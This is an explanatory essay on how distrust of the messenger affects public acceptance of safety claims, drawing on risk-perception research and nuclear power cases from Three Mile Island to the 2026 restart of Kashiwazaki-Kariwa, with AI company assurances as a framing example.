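# How distrust of the messenger shapes public acceptance of AI safety claims

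## Why people judge the speaker when they cannot judge the risk

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a reactor, a vaccine or an AI system is safe. They learn about its dangers from others, such as the company that built it, the agency that licensed it, a scientist on television or a neighbour. Since at least the 1980s, risk researchers have studied how people decide whether to believe such sources, mostly in cases involving nuclear power, chemicals, food and medicine. People now face the same decision with AI companies. When a company releases a new model and says it is safe, almost no one who hears the claim can test it, because they lack the computing power and the internal test results, and most would not know how to use either.

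In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google, conceded that people outside an AI developer are often ill-equipped to judge whether it acts on its stated principles. They compared this with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that back up its safety claims, rather than because of its publicity. Even those safeguards sometimes fail, as crashes shortly before 2020 had shown. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to make claims specific enough for evidence to count for or against them. When listeners cannot get such evidence, they can judge only the speaker.

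A *messenger* is a person or organization that makes a *safety claim*, which is a statement about how dangerous a technology is. An *assurance* says the danger is small, and a *warning* says it is large. Public debate tends to confuse whether people believe a safety claim with whether they accept the technology and whether the messenger deserves belief. Any one of these can easily be true without the others. Somebody can believe a company's assurance about its chatbot and still not want the chatbot in a school, and thousands of people can believe a fraudster.

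### Social trust and confidence

The everyday word "trust" covers at least two things. *Confidence* is the expectation, based on past performance, that things will continue to go as they have. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines *social trust* as "the willingness to rely on those who have the responsibility" for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and public safety generally. This willingness depends on the risk managers' perceived honesty, intentions and values. An air passenger can rely on confidence because so many flights have landed safely. A new AI model has no comparable record, so its developer has to ask for social trust.

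The same three researchers, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, proposed that people trust those who seem to share their values on the matter at hand. They surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a model in which shared values produce trust, and trust raises the perceived benefits of a technology and lowers its perceived risks. People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is of little use. This link weakened when the researchers held trust constant, which suggests that trust in the people in charge influences both opinions. A survey taken at one time cannot show that trust came first, and later research on genetically modified food gave good reason to think that it often does not.

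Relying on trust in a speaker instead of judging the risk oneself is called the *trust heuristic*. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, describe it as a way to reach a judgement under uncertainty with little time or attention. Trust in a messenger affects whether people notice information, how believable they find it and what they conclude from it. For example, if one source says to avoid cucumbers during an outbreak of food poisoning and another says to avoid sprouts, consumers tend to follow the source they trust more. The heuristic is sensible, but it predictably fails when the trusted source has an interest in the answer or does not know the subject.

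People's trust also depends on the job. Bearth and Siegrist note that someone may trust a pharmaceutical company's employees to develop a safe and effective medicine but be much less willing to have them regulate it or report on its risks. An AI company that publishes its own safety results is asking people to trust it in several of these jobs at once.

### How much of perceived risk trust explains

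In the best-known test of the trust heuristic, a small study called *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000), 91 participants rated 25 hazardous technologies and activities on how risky and how beneficial each was, how much they knew about it, and how far they trusted the authorities who managed it. For hazards that participants knew little about, trust correlated strongly with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. For hazards they felt they knew well, trust did not correlate significantly with either judgement. An intuitive interpretation is that people rely on trust when they lack the knowledge to judge a hazard themselves. Someone who cycles to work doesn't need an authority's opinion on bicycles, but has little else to use when faced with a question about an unfamiliar pesticide.

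A year later Sjöberg (2001), in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust*, argued that researchers had overrated trust. In the data then available, the correlation between trust and perceived risk was about 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so differences in trust accounted for about 9% of the differences in perceived risk.

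Sjöberg suggested that part of the perceived risk that trust does not explain comes from a belief that technologies have many undiscovered effects. Members of the public and politicians held this belief, and it predicted their perceived risk better than trust did. Experts on nuclear waste seemed to think that little in their field remained unknown. Listeners may discount an assurance because they suspect the speaker of lying or because they think the speaker cannot know the risk either, and a reputation for candour reduces only the suspicion of lying.

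Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, argued that the link has no single strength. Their 2007 analysis of the empirical studies, carried out with Gutscher, did not show that the link was generally strong or generally weak. Its strength depended chiefly on how morally important people thought the issue was and how much they believed they knew about it. If so, an average of 0.3 could hide a close link among people who think the issue is important and feel they know little about it, and almost no link among everyone else.

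A much larger study has since tested the part of this answer that concerns knowledge and did not support it. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study from 2000 with 1,070 participants and 33 risks, collecting 35,310 sets of ratings. They preregistered their plan and used the original questions almost word for word. Their sample combined US residents recruited online with students in Germany and the Netherlands, whereas the original study used only American students.

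Participants with more trust perceived less risk. The correlation between their average ratings was −0.22, or about 5% of the variation, somewhat below Sjöberg's figure. But the link was no stronger where people felt they knew little. When trust was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), perceived risk was 0.15 standard deviations lower at low knowledge and 0.18 lower at high knowledge. The difference is tiny and in the opposite direction from the original finding. Pauer and colleagues found the same reversed pattern when they kept to the original 25 hazards and when they used the original method of analysis.

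The replication paper offers two explanations. The original sample may have been too small and produced a false positive, or people may have changed since 2000, with the internet making them readier to rely on their own assessments. Present evidence doesn't show which is right. Either way, the claim that trust matters *only* to people who know little no longer has good support, and the replication deserves far more weight than the original on that point. The replication does not disprove the trust heuristic itself, since trust predicted perceived risk at every level of knowledge.

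In an exploratory analysis that they had not planned in detail, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered slightly more to people who felt they had too little personal control over a risk (0.13 standard deviations at low control, 0.10 at high control). This is plausible, because people who cannot protect themselves have reason to care who is protecting them. But the evidence is thin, since the gap is as small as the one for knowledge.

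The wording of both studies is also a problem, because participants rated their "confidence" in the authorities regulating each hazard, which is closer to perceived competence than to shared values. Pauer and colleagues also asked whether the authorities were motivated to prevent harm, and found the same reversed pattern for perceived risk. They did not measure moral importance, so that half of Earle and Siegrist's answer remains open.

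The average link between trust and perceived risk may also be weak because messengers do not always say that the danger is small. Trust makes people more inclined to believe a messenger, so when a trusted authority issues a warning, trust should *raise* perceived risk. Bearth and Siegrist report a COVID-19 study in which people with high social trust saw a greater risk of infection, while people with high general trust, a broad faith in others, saw a smaller one. Averaging over hazards where officials reassure and hazards where they warn will therefore produce a weaker link than exists in either group. Warnings cannot explain away the evidence against the finding about knowledge, though. As Pauer and colleagues point out, the reversed pattern also appeared for microwave ovens and police actions, about which authorities seldom issue warnings.

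AI was not among the 33 risks, but *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on a mid-2023 survey about it of 1,099 US adults. Perceived AI risk correlated with trust in AI companies at −0.39 and with trust in government at −0.31, or about 15% and 10% of the variation. These shares are larger than the general studies found, but part of the figure for companies comes from how the survey measured trust in them. One of the three questions asked whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it, and answering no is partly a judgment about the risk itself.

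The survey also measured belief about danger separately from acceptance. Among otherwise similar people, one standard deviation more trust in AI companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development. When Bullock and colleagues also controlled for perceived risk, the figure fell to 0.14, and a smaller link between trust in companies and opposition to bans disappeared. This is the pattern to expect if trust affects acceptance partly by making the technology seem less dangerous, although a survey taken once cannot show which came first. People with more trust in government, other things equal, gave *more* support to slowing AI down, presumably because they thought the government could do it competently.

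Better explanations may not help a messenger whom people already distrust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, describes a study in which general information about AI ethics had little effect on citizens' trust or support for policy. Their existing trust in government or AI and their existing worries about privacy predicted their answers better than the information did.

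### Social amplification, from an event to its ripples

The studies so far treat a person, a hazard and an authority in isolation, but in practice people hear about risks through many intermediaries, often after something has gone wrong. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why an event that experts consider minor sometimes causes enormous public concern and expense. Their example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident ruined the plant's owner financially and led to stricter regulation of the whole industry and public opposition to it.

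The framework uses a metaphor from communications engineering, where a transmitter can strengthen or weaken a signal. The process starts with an *event*, such as an accident, the discovery of pollution or a report of a danger. News of the event then passes through *stations*: the scientists who assess it, the agency in charge, journalists, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. Each station selects some of what it receives, adds an interpretation and sends on a new message. The messenger's identity matters at this stage. Kasperson and colleagues thought that people might accept a statement from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates where they would doubt a nuclear industry press release. Heavy coverage, open disagreement between experts, dramatic presentation and evocative words can all strengthen the signal.

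People then interpret what the event implies about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal of alarm if people read it as a sign that nobody understands or properly controls the technology. Some of the examples Kasperson and colleagues give involve no accident. When a regulator or company official resigns on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that the managers are concealing the risks. If regulators say that a contaminant in drinking water poses a very low risk compared with other risks, people may take this to mean that the regulators do not care about those who will be harmed.

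Finally, the effects spread in *ripples* from the direct victims to the company or agency responsible, then to the rest of the industry, and in extreme cases to other technologies. A *spillover* is a change in belief about one technology, product or firm because of events involving another. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the cheese were delighted at first, but then worldwide consumption from all producers fell by more than 25%. Kasperson and colleagues also suggested that Three Mile Island might have increased public concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, but they were guessing, and spillover from nuclear reactors to genetic engineering is much harder to believe than spillover between makers of the same cheese.

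The process can also reduce concern about a risk. In 1988, smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in houses attracted far less concern than their death tolls would suggest. Under the framework, these are cases of attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring claims could offset frightening ones, even in balanced coverage. Their view is close to the asymmetry principle in Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

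Bearth and Siegrist object that saying society has "amplified" a risk implies that somebody knows the right level of concern and is the right person to trust. Kasperson and colleagues had written that there is no "true" risk for society to distort, but the puzzle they began from is a puzzle only if one takes the experts' assessment as the baseline. Bearth and Siegrist see the same assumption in complaints that the public has lost trust in science or government. They call this a "trust deficit model", in which the risk manager decides which sources deserve trust and then treats public doubt as a defect to repair. They add that surveys mostly show trust in such institutions fluctuating rather than steadily falling.

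The framework is also hard to test. Bearth and Siegrist say it has too many interdependent parts to be tested as a whole, and *Trust, transparency, and social context* (2003), a chapter written to make it more testable, had already acknowledged the difficulty. The framework works best as a list of things to investigate. A researcher studying spillover can measure whether belief in one company's claims fell after an event at another without first deciding how worried people should have been.

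### What an assurance is worth

Judging the speaker can look like a lapse in reasoning, a way of avoiding the evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows why it often is not. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and the company then says that it is safe. How far the listener should move depends on how often the company would say "safe" about a safe system and how often it would say the same about a dangerous one:

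P(dangerous, given "safe") = P("safe" if dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P("safe")

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and that the company would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. The probability that the system is dangerous and the company calls it safe is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The probability that it is safe and the company calls it safe is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. Once the company has called the system safe, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.792), or 18.5%. The assurance gives the listener reason to lower their estimate by only 1.5 percentage points.

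If a tester that passes 95% of safe systems but only 30% of dangerous ones passes this one, the chance that the system is dangerous is 0.06 ÷ 0.82, or 7.3%. The tester makes more mistakes than the company about safe systems, but its verdict is more informative because the tester would probably have failed a dangerous system.

| Messenger | Says "safe" if safe | Says "safe" if dangerous | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "not safe" |
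|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 99% | 90% | 18.5% | 71% |
| Tester | 95% | 30% | 7.3% | 78% |

The last column shows what happens if this same company says that its system is *not* safe. The chance of danger rises from 20% to 71%, because the company would so rarely say that about a safe system. Listeners more readily believe a *statement against interest*, a claim that appears to harm the person who makes it, but only while they think the admission really does harm that person.

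The calculation is the same whether a figure of 90% describes a company that hides dangers or an honest one whose tests miss them. Sjöberg's point about unknown effects therefore enters the calculation in the same place as distrust. An empty assurance, which the company would give equally often whether or not the danger was real, leaves the listener at 20%. Belief in danger should rise after an assurance only if the listener takes the announcement itself as a bad sign, for instance by wondering why the company felt a need to make it.

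Economists reached a related result by studying what they call cheap talk, statements that take no money or effort to make. In Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 model, as *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises it, a speaker's words carry less information the more the speaker's aims differ from the listener's, until they carry none. In a later model by Sobel, a speaker who expects to meet the same listener again may be more honest to build credibility. A company with many future products to sell has some incentive to do the same, though a weaker one if nobody will ever find out that an assurance was false.

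A speaker can go beyond cheap talk by sending a *costly signal*, an act or commitment that would hurt the speaker if the claim were false, or by submitting to an *outside check*, an examination by a body that the developer does not control. An outside check still requires trust, because the listener has to believe that the tester would pass only 30% of dangerous systems. If the tester depends on the company's goodwill and would pass 80% of them, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 17.4%, which is little better than the company's own word.

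In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that pollsters can easily find out whom people trust, but that it is much harder to find out who is trustworthy, because untrustworthy people have to disguise the fact in order to succeed. Non-experts must therefore rely on indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, which an audit can help provide. O'Neill is sceptical of much that passes for accountability, since it often produces long reports that only specialists can use. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives a better model, a shop that takes back socks and refunds the money without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them evidence they can understand.

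O'Neill concludes from this that more trust is the wrong aim. The savers who gave their money to Bernard Madoff, who ran a vast investment fraud, trusted him too much. O'Neill writes that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." In the example of the AI company, a listener who assumes the company is as good as the tester at catching dangerous systems will believe the chance of danger is about 7% when it is 18.5%. A listener who assumes the tester merely speaks for the company will stay near 20% when the evidence supports 7.3%. A campaign to raise trust in all speakers would help the second listener but make the first one's mistake more common.

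## Nuclear power before and after its accidents

Much of what researchers know about trust and safety claims comes from nuclear power, where operators and regulators have spent decades reassuring people who live near reactors. In Slovic's account, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strengthened the opinions people already held about the nuclear industry. Those who trusted the industry noticed that the plant's safety systems had shut the reactor down and contained most of the radiation. Those who distrusted it noticed that the operators had not understood what was going wrong, and concluded that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

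### The asymmetry principle

Slovic, an American psychologist, used this episode in 1993 to help explain his asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. His main evidence was an experiment in which 103 college students read 45 invented news events, some good and some bad, about the management of a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students rated how strongly each event would change their trust in the plant's managers, from 1 for a very small effect to 7 for a very powerful one.

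The bad news had much larger effects. Half of the students gave a 6 or a 7 to the news that people living near the plant had worse health than average, but only 18.3% did so when the news was that the neighbours had better health than average. The good news with the strongest effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down, which 38.4% rated 6 or 7. No other good news scored close to that, but the same score would have been fairly ordinary for bad news.

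Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry:

- Bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a definite incident, whereas a day on which a reactor runs safely hardly counts as an event at all.
- People give bad events more weight once they have noticed them.
- People find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news.
- Distrust feeds on itself. People avoid those they distrust, and so miss the experiences that might change their minds. They also interpret new events to fit what they already think, as both sides did after Three Mile Island.

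The experiment was limited because students predicted how they would react to hypothetical events, and people are often poor at predicting their own reactions. The paired events were also not true opposites. Radiation is an obvious possible explanation for poor health near a reactor, but people don't expect a reactor to make its neighbours healthier, so good health there is weak evidence about the managers.

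Bad news should often change people's beliefs more than good news does, even if they are unbiased. Suppose a well-run plant has a serious incident in 2% of years, a badly run plant has one in 20% of years, and a resident thinks there is a 20% chance the local plant is badly run. If the plant has an incident this year, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.016), or 71%. If the year passes quietly, the chance falls only to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.784), or 17%. After one incident, it would take twelve quiet years in a row for the resident's estimate to fall back below 20%.

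This resident also has to assume that the plant reports its incidents. If a badly run plant hides nine out of ten incidents, it will report one in 2% of years, as often as the well-run plant, and the resident can't use a clean record to tell the two apart. Confidence based on past performance therefore depends on honest record-keeping.

### What people already believe

Slovic's fourth reason can conflict with the principle that trust is fragile. If people interpret events to fit their existing opinions, those who trust an industry should not lose that trust easily. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) tested this in *New Information and Social Trust* with two surveys covering the nuclear power and food supply industries. Both the type of news and people's initial trust affected how much they trusted the industry afterwards. People who had distrusted the industry trusted it less than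 the others did after both good and bad news.

In the nuclear survey, people with little trust in the industry viewed every kind of news less favourably than trusting people did. They also found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people found it. Publishing a good safety result will therefore help an operator least among the people it most needs to persuade.

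Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food to find the source of the asymmetry. As in Slovic's experiment, negative events had a greater effect on trust than positive ones. Negative information might carry more weight with everyone. But most British people who had an opinion on such food opposed it, so opponents might instead be giving more weight to news that fit their views and lowering the average.

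The answers mostly supported the second explanation. People with clear views for or against genetically modified food interpreted events in line with those views. Negative events still had a larger effect than positive ones only among people with intermediate attitudes. The asymmetry principle therefore seems to describe undecided people better than the public as a whole, and it should matter most while a technology is new and few people have made up their minds. Respondents were again reacting to events on a questionnaire and did not have to decide what to eat.

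Poortinga and Pidgeon also asked what would maintain trust in the regulation of such crops. The four measures that stood out were labelling the products, consulting the public, making companies liable for any damage, and providing a test that could detect modified produce. Like Slovic's citizens' board, most of these give outsiders some power over the company or some means of checking it. Liability also makes a company's safety claims more credible, because the company has to pay if its product causes damage.

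### Yucca Mountain and France

In 1987 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to study a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, as a permanent store for the country's most radioactive waste. The department's experts considered the danger small, but most Nevadans opposed the plan, and the store never opened. Slovic thought distrust of the department was a large part of the reason, and he rejected the common view that the public was merely ignorant or irrational. He noted that Americans readily accept the radiation from X-rays and the chemicals in prescription drugs because they trust the doctors who manage those risks.

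The French case suggests that public acceptance of nuclear power depends on trust as well as perceived risk. France got most of its electricity from reactors, yet Slovic found that the French perceived the risk of nuclear power to be as high as Americans did. But they had much more trust in the people who ran the plants. The state ran the nuclear programme, and the national electricity company had a reputation for competence and for putting service ahead of profit.

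In the surveys described earlier, people with more trust usually perceived less risk. French people trusted the operators but still perceived a high risk. If trust made them more willing to live with reactors, it did so without convincing them that reactors were harmless. They may have thought that the technology was dangerous but well managed.

France and the United States differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that trust caused their different experiences with nuclear power. France had little coal, oil or gas, so it had more to gain from nuclear power. Its centralized government also gave opponents fewer opportunities to stop a project. Slovic himself blamed much of the American conflict on the country's "remarkable form of participatory democracy", in which courts, hearings and a critical press constantly expose failures. The public in a country with fewer such institutions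 might be more trusting even if the operators were no more trustworthy.

A later study from China suggests that trust in an operator's intentions and trust in its ability affect acceptance in different ways. Xiao, Liu and Feldman (2017), in *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, surveyed 491 people who lived or worked within 30 kilometres of the Qinshan plant. They distinguished goodwill trust, the belief that the authorities are sincere and reliable, from competence trust, the belief that they can manage the plant. People with more goodwill trust perceived less risk, and people with more competence trust perceived more benefit. Both groups were more accepting of nuclear power as a result, at least in the statistical model that best fitted the answers.

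Nearly a quarter of that survey's respondents worked at the plant, and its findings are only correlations. But if the result holds elsewhere, an operator that proves its skill will not necessarily make its neighbours feel safer, because they may still wonder whether it would tell them about a problem.

### Tokyo Electric Power before and after Fukushima

In August 2002 the Japanese government disclosed that Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants for years, in some cases to conceal cracks in reactor parts. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by the following April it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. People living near the plants now knew that TEPCO's clean record was partly false, so the record was useless as evidence of safety.

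In 2007 an earthquake struck near the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata Prefecture, on Japan's north-west coast. The plant has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in the world. Gulf Times' *Anti-nuclear novice wins Japan election* describes radiation leaks and fires at the plant, while World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* says that the earthquake damaged the site but not the reactors. As with Three Mile Island, both descriptions can be accurate yet leave readers with very different impressions.

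On 11 March 2011, a much larger earthquake sent a tsunami into TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant on the Pacific coast. Waves of up to 15 metres went over sea walls less than 6 metres high, and three reactors melted down. As Bearth and Siegrist observe, nobody can prevent a tsunami, so an accident that people blame on nature need not reduce their trust in reactor operators. But people had chosen to build this plant on an earthquake-prone coast, which drew attention back to human decisions. Support for nuclear power and trust in it collapsed in Japan.

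The accident damaged trust in some official statements about radiation more than in others. Afterwards, the Japanese government stored contaminated soil and waste at a site in Okuma and Futaba, two of the towns closest to the plant. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* (Zabirova, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,558 people from these towns and neighbouring Tomioka, most of whom now live elsewhere and do not want to return. Of those who answered the question, 57.7% trusted what the authorities told them about the storage site, though most of these answered "probably yes" rather than "yes".

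Trust and acceptance often went together in this survey, but many people had one without the other. Of those who trusted the official information, 79.4% accepted the storage site, compared with 46.8% of those who did not trust it. People who accepted the site without trusting the information may have decided that the waste had to go somewhere, or that already contaminated towns were the least bad place for it. An official who saw only the overall acceptance rate of 65.4% could easily mistake some of that acceptance for belief in the official information.

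People who worried about genetic damage from radiation had about one-fifth the odds of trusting the authorities that unworried people had, after Zabirova and colleagues adjusted for acceptance of the site, mental health, sex and place of residence. Either the worry or the distrust could have come first. The survey also covered only people who had kept their official registration in the towns for 13 years, and those who had given it up may well have been more distrustful.

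### Why Germany reacted more strongly than Britain or France

People outside Japan had no dealings with TEPCO, so any effect of the Fukushima accident on their opinions of their own countries' reactors was a spillover. The effect varied greatly between countries. *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe* contrasts two models of such changes, "event and effect" and "challenge and response". Germany and Britain reacted differently despite being similar countries, which suggests that the accident alone did not determine the effect.

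Germany had planned to close its reactors gradually, but after Fukushima it decided to close them much faster. Chancellor Angela Merkel, until then a strong supporter of nuclear power, said she was no longer willing to accept even the small remaining risk. According to Bearth and Siegrist, German politicians changed course partly because they feared losing the public's trust shortly before elections. If so, expected distrust affected policy before anyone could know how much trust the politicians would have lost. Because Merkel was known to have supported nuclear power, her change of mind gave the public another reason to think the danger was serious.

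News coverage of Fukushima also differed by country. Bearth and Siegrist cite a comparison by Kepplinger and Lemke in which German and Swiss journalists focused on what the accident meant for their own countries' reactors, while French and British journalists focused on the tsunami as a natural disaster. They also cite a study in which American newspapers treated Fukushima as an isolated natural disaster.

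The coverage may have reflected the difference in opinion as well as contributing to it, because journalists write for the public they have. Germany had a long history of protest against nuclear power, and German editors knew their readers would want to hear about German reactors. Bearth and Siegrist think the coverage had some influence but accept that nobody can fully separate its effect from that of the national background.

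Bearth and Siegrist report that acceptance of nuclear power fell after the 2011 Fukushima accident more because people saw less benefit in it than because they saw more risk. Before the accident, many Europeans accepted nuclear power reluctantly because they thought their countries needed it. Afterward, a German ethics commission recommended abandoning nuclear power and promoted renewable energy instead. The public heard that the replacement would be easy, clean and inexpensive, and people who believed this no longer saw much reason to keep the reactors.

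The surveys behind that finding come from Switzerland, which also decided not to replace its old reactors. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed 463 people in the German-speaking part of the country in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the accident, and in October 2011. Because the same people answered before and after a real accident, this is much better evidence of change than ratings of invented news. Acceptance fell after the accident, but the surveys do not show that the promise of an easy replacement caused perceived benefits to fall. Applying that explanation to Germany also assumes that Germans reacted much as the Swiss did.

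The British evidence fits the explanation well. UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, reports that only about a third of people in Britain favoured nuclear power unconditionally, but a small majority favoured it if it would help tackle climate change. Researchers who studied this "reluctant acceptance" before Fukushima warned that a major nuclear accident would change it dramatically, but Poortinga (2014) found that any effect of Fukushima on British opinion had disappeared within months, and that opposition even dropped. British people still thought they needed low-carbon electricity, and nobody in authority had told them that giving up reactors would be easy.

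The British journalist George Monbiot, whom Poortinga quotes, became a well-known convert to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. He wrote that he was "no longer nuclear-neutral" and now supported the technology. He reasoned that a huge earthquake and tsunami had struck an old plant with poor safety features, yet as far as he knew nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation. His opinion of nuclear power improved even though he did not excuse the plant's operator and wrote of a familiar history of poor design and corner-cutting.

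The spillover in France is harder to judge. French coverage resembled British coverage, and Slovic had found high trust in French operators two decades earlier. Both would tend to limit the spillover, but neither shows whether French opinion changed after the accident.

People living near a nuclear plant in China became more wary for a time after the Fukushima accident. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that acceptance, perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust had all recovered when the same area was surveyed three years after the accident. Trust can evidently return fairly quickly when someone else was responsible for the failure. TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima plant, has had much more difficulty regaining it.

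### The return of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO wanted to restart two of the seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which had been idle since soon after Fukushima. In 2021 security failures at the plant came to light, including flawed employee identity checks and broken intruder detectors. The national regulator barred TEPCO from operating the plant and, as Huanqiu reports, did not lift the ban until December 2023. By then, according to Niigata Prefecture's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の再稼働問題について*, the regulator had concluded that TEPCO could be expected to correct its own failings and had found no reason to think it technically unfit to run a reactor.

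Niigata Prefecture treated the decision about a restart as three separate questions: whether Japan needed the plant, whether the plant was safe, and whether TEPCO could be trusted. In February 2025, the prefecture's own technical committee reported on 22 safety matters and saw no particular safety problem in 18. On the other four, which included TEPCO's fitness as an operator, it said only that it did not reject the regulator's judgement. The report therefore gave residents little independent evidence about the company itself.

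Meanwhile the national government tried to persuade the public. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy advertised in newspapers, on television and radio, online, at Niigata station and on buses, according to its *新潟県内における広報事業の効果についての調査結果* (2025). Officials also held meetings in 28 of the prefecture's municipalities, which 562 people attended. TEPCO promised the prefecture 100 billion yen, about $641 million, over ten years. The company's spokesman said it was "firmly committed to never repeating such an accident", according to Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world’s biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima*.

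The money might have made a restart more attractive, but it was not evidence that the plant was safe. TEPCO had the same reason to offer it whether or not the reactors were safe. A citizens' board with the power to close the plant, the measure Slovic's students had found most persuasive, would have been better evidence, because an operator hiding problems would have had more to fear from it.

Niigata Prefecture sent a questionnaire to its residents in September 2025. Nagaoka City's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所について* (2025) gives the results from 3,360 replies, a response rate of 56%. Of the respondents, 69% were worried about TEPCO running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and 60% did not think the conditions for a restart were in place, while 37% did. But 48% agreed and 50% disagreed that the plant should stay shut regardless of any safety measures.

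Press reports mixed up these answers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6 reboots after delay* says that about 60% of residents opposed the restart and 37% supported it, but those figures come from a question about whether the conditions for a restart were in place. Some of that 60% would presumably have accepted a later restart, after more work on evacuation routes or with another company in charge. Residents were much more evenly divided over whether the plant should ever run again.

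Nagaoka City, most of which lies within 30 kilometres of the plant, published a closer analysis of the 649 replies from its own residents. Of these, 72% were worried about TEPCO as the operator and 26% were not. The two groups saw the plant very differently:

| Share of Nagaoka residents who thought that | Worried about TEPCO | Not worried about TEPCO |
|---|---|---|
| The plant had taken sufficient measures after Fukushima | 38.6% | 84.7% |
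| Its safety was fully or mostly assured | 30.8% | 67.5% |
| A restart would help to secure the electricity supply | 65.4% | 94.5% |
| A restart would help against global warming | 54.0% | 74.8% |
| A restart would be good for local jobs and business | 59.1% | 87.7% |

These people were judging the same plant and safety work, but those who distrusted TEPCO were less than half as likely to think the work was sufficient. They also saw fewer benefits, even though a reactor produces the same electricity whoever runs it. This suggests that some people's general opinion of nuclear power shaped all their answers, including the one about TEPCO. The table therefore can't show how many would have changed their minds if another company had applied to run the plant.

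Not everyone who accepted the restart trusted the company. Of the Nagaoka residents who thought the conditions were in place, 45.9% were still worried about TEPCO running the plant. Even among those who were not worried about TEPCO, 82.2% doubted that they would receive enough compensation after an accident.

The city's residents also chose the three considerations that mattered most to them. When analysts weighted these choices by rank, worry about TEPCO received the most points (13.6%), just ahead of the safety measures (13.2%). Among residents who were sure that the conditions were in place, worry about TEPCO received only 3.9%, while the electricity supply received 27.0%. These supporters may still have doubted TEPCO, but other considerations mattered more to most of them.

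Local mayors seem to have understood the problem, and in 2025 they in effect asked for another messenger to back TEPCO's assurances. They asked the national government to take the lead in creating a management system for the plant that residents could trust, and to take responsibility for compensation. That August, ministers agreed to set up a team, under a deputy chief cabinet secretary, to strengthen monitoring of how TEPCO ran the plant.

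Public doubts did not stop the restart of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. In an online survey of people living within 30 kilometres of the plant, 61% said the conditions for a restart had not been met (Jiji Press, *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant*, 2025). Governor Hideyo Hanazumi approved the restart, and the prefectural assembly followed in December, "overriding the concerns of local residents" (Ryall, *Japan*, 2025). About 300 people protested outside the assembly, according to DW.

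TEPCO started the first reactor in January 2026, a day late because of a faulty alarm. It soon shut the reactor down after another alarm sounded and replacing a part did not fix the problem. The plant's chief, Takeyuki Inagaki, later said it had been "my responsibility to decide to shut the plant" and investigate further. Residents who trusted the company could take this as proof that it now put safety first, while those who distrusted it could wonder why it still could not start a reactor properly after years of preparation. This would repeat the disagreement over Three Mile Island on a small scale, though nobody appears to have measured how Niigata's residents took the news.

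The company tried again and succeeded. Yamaguchi reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that by June the plant was helping Japan meet electricity demand during a global oil crisis. On 31 May Hanazumi won a third term with 554,012 votes, about two-thirds of the total, against 230,721 and 43,089 for two rivals who had criticized his handling of the restart. In 2016 Niigata had elected a governor who opposed restarting the plant, and an exit poll had found voters against a restart by 73% to 27%.

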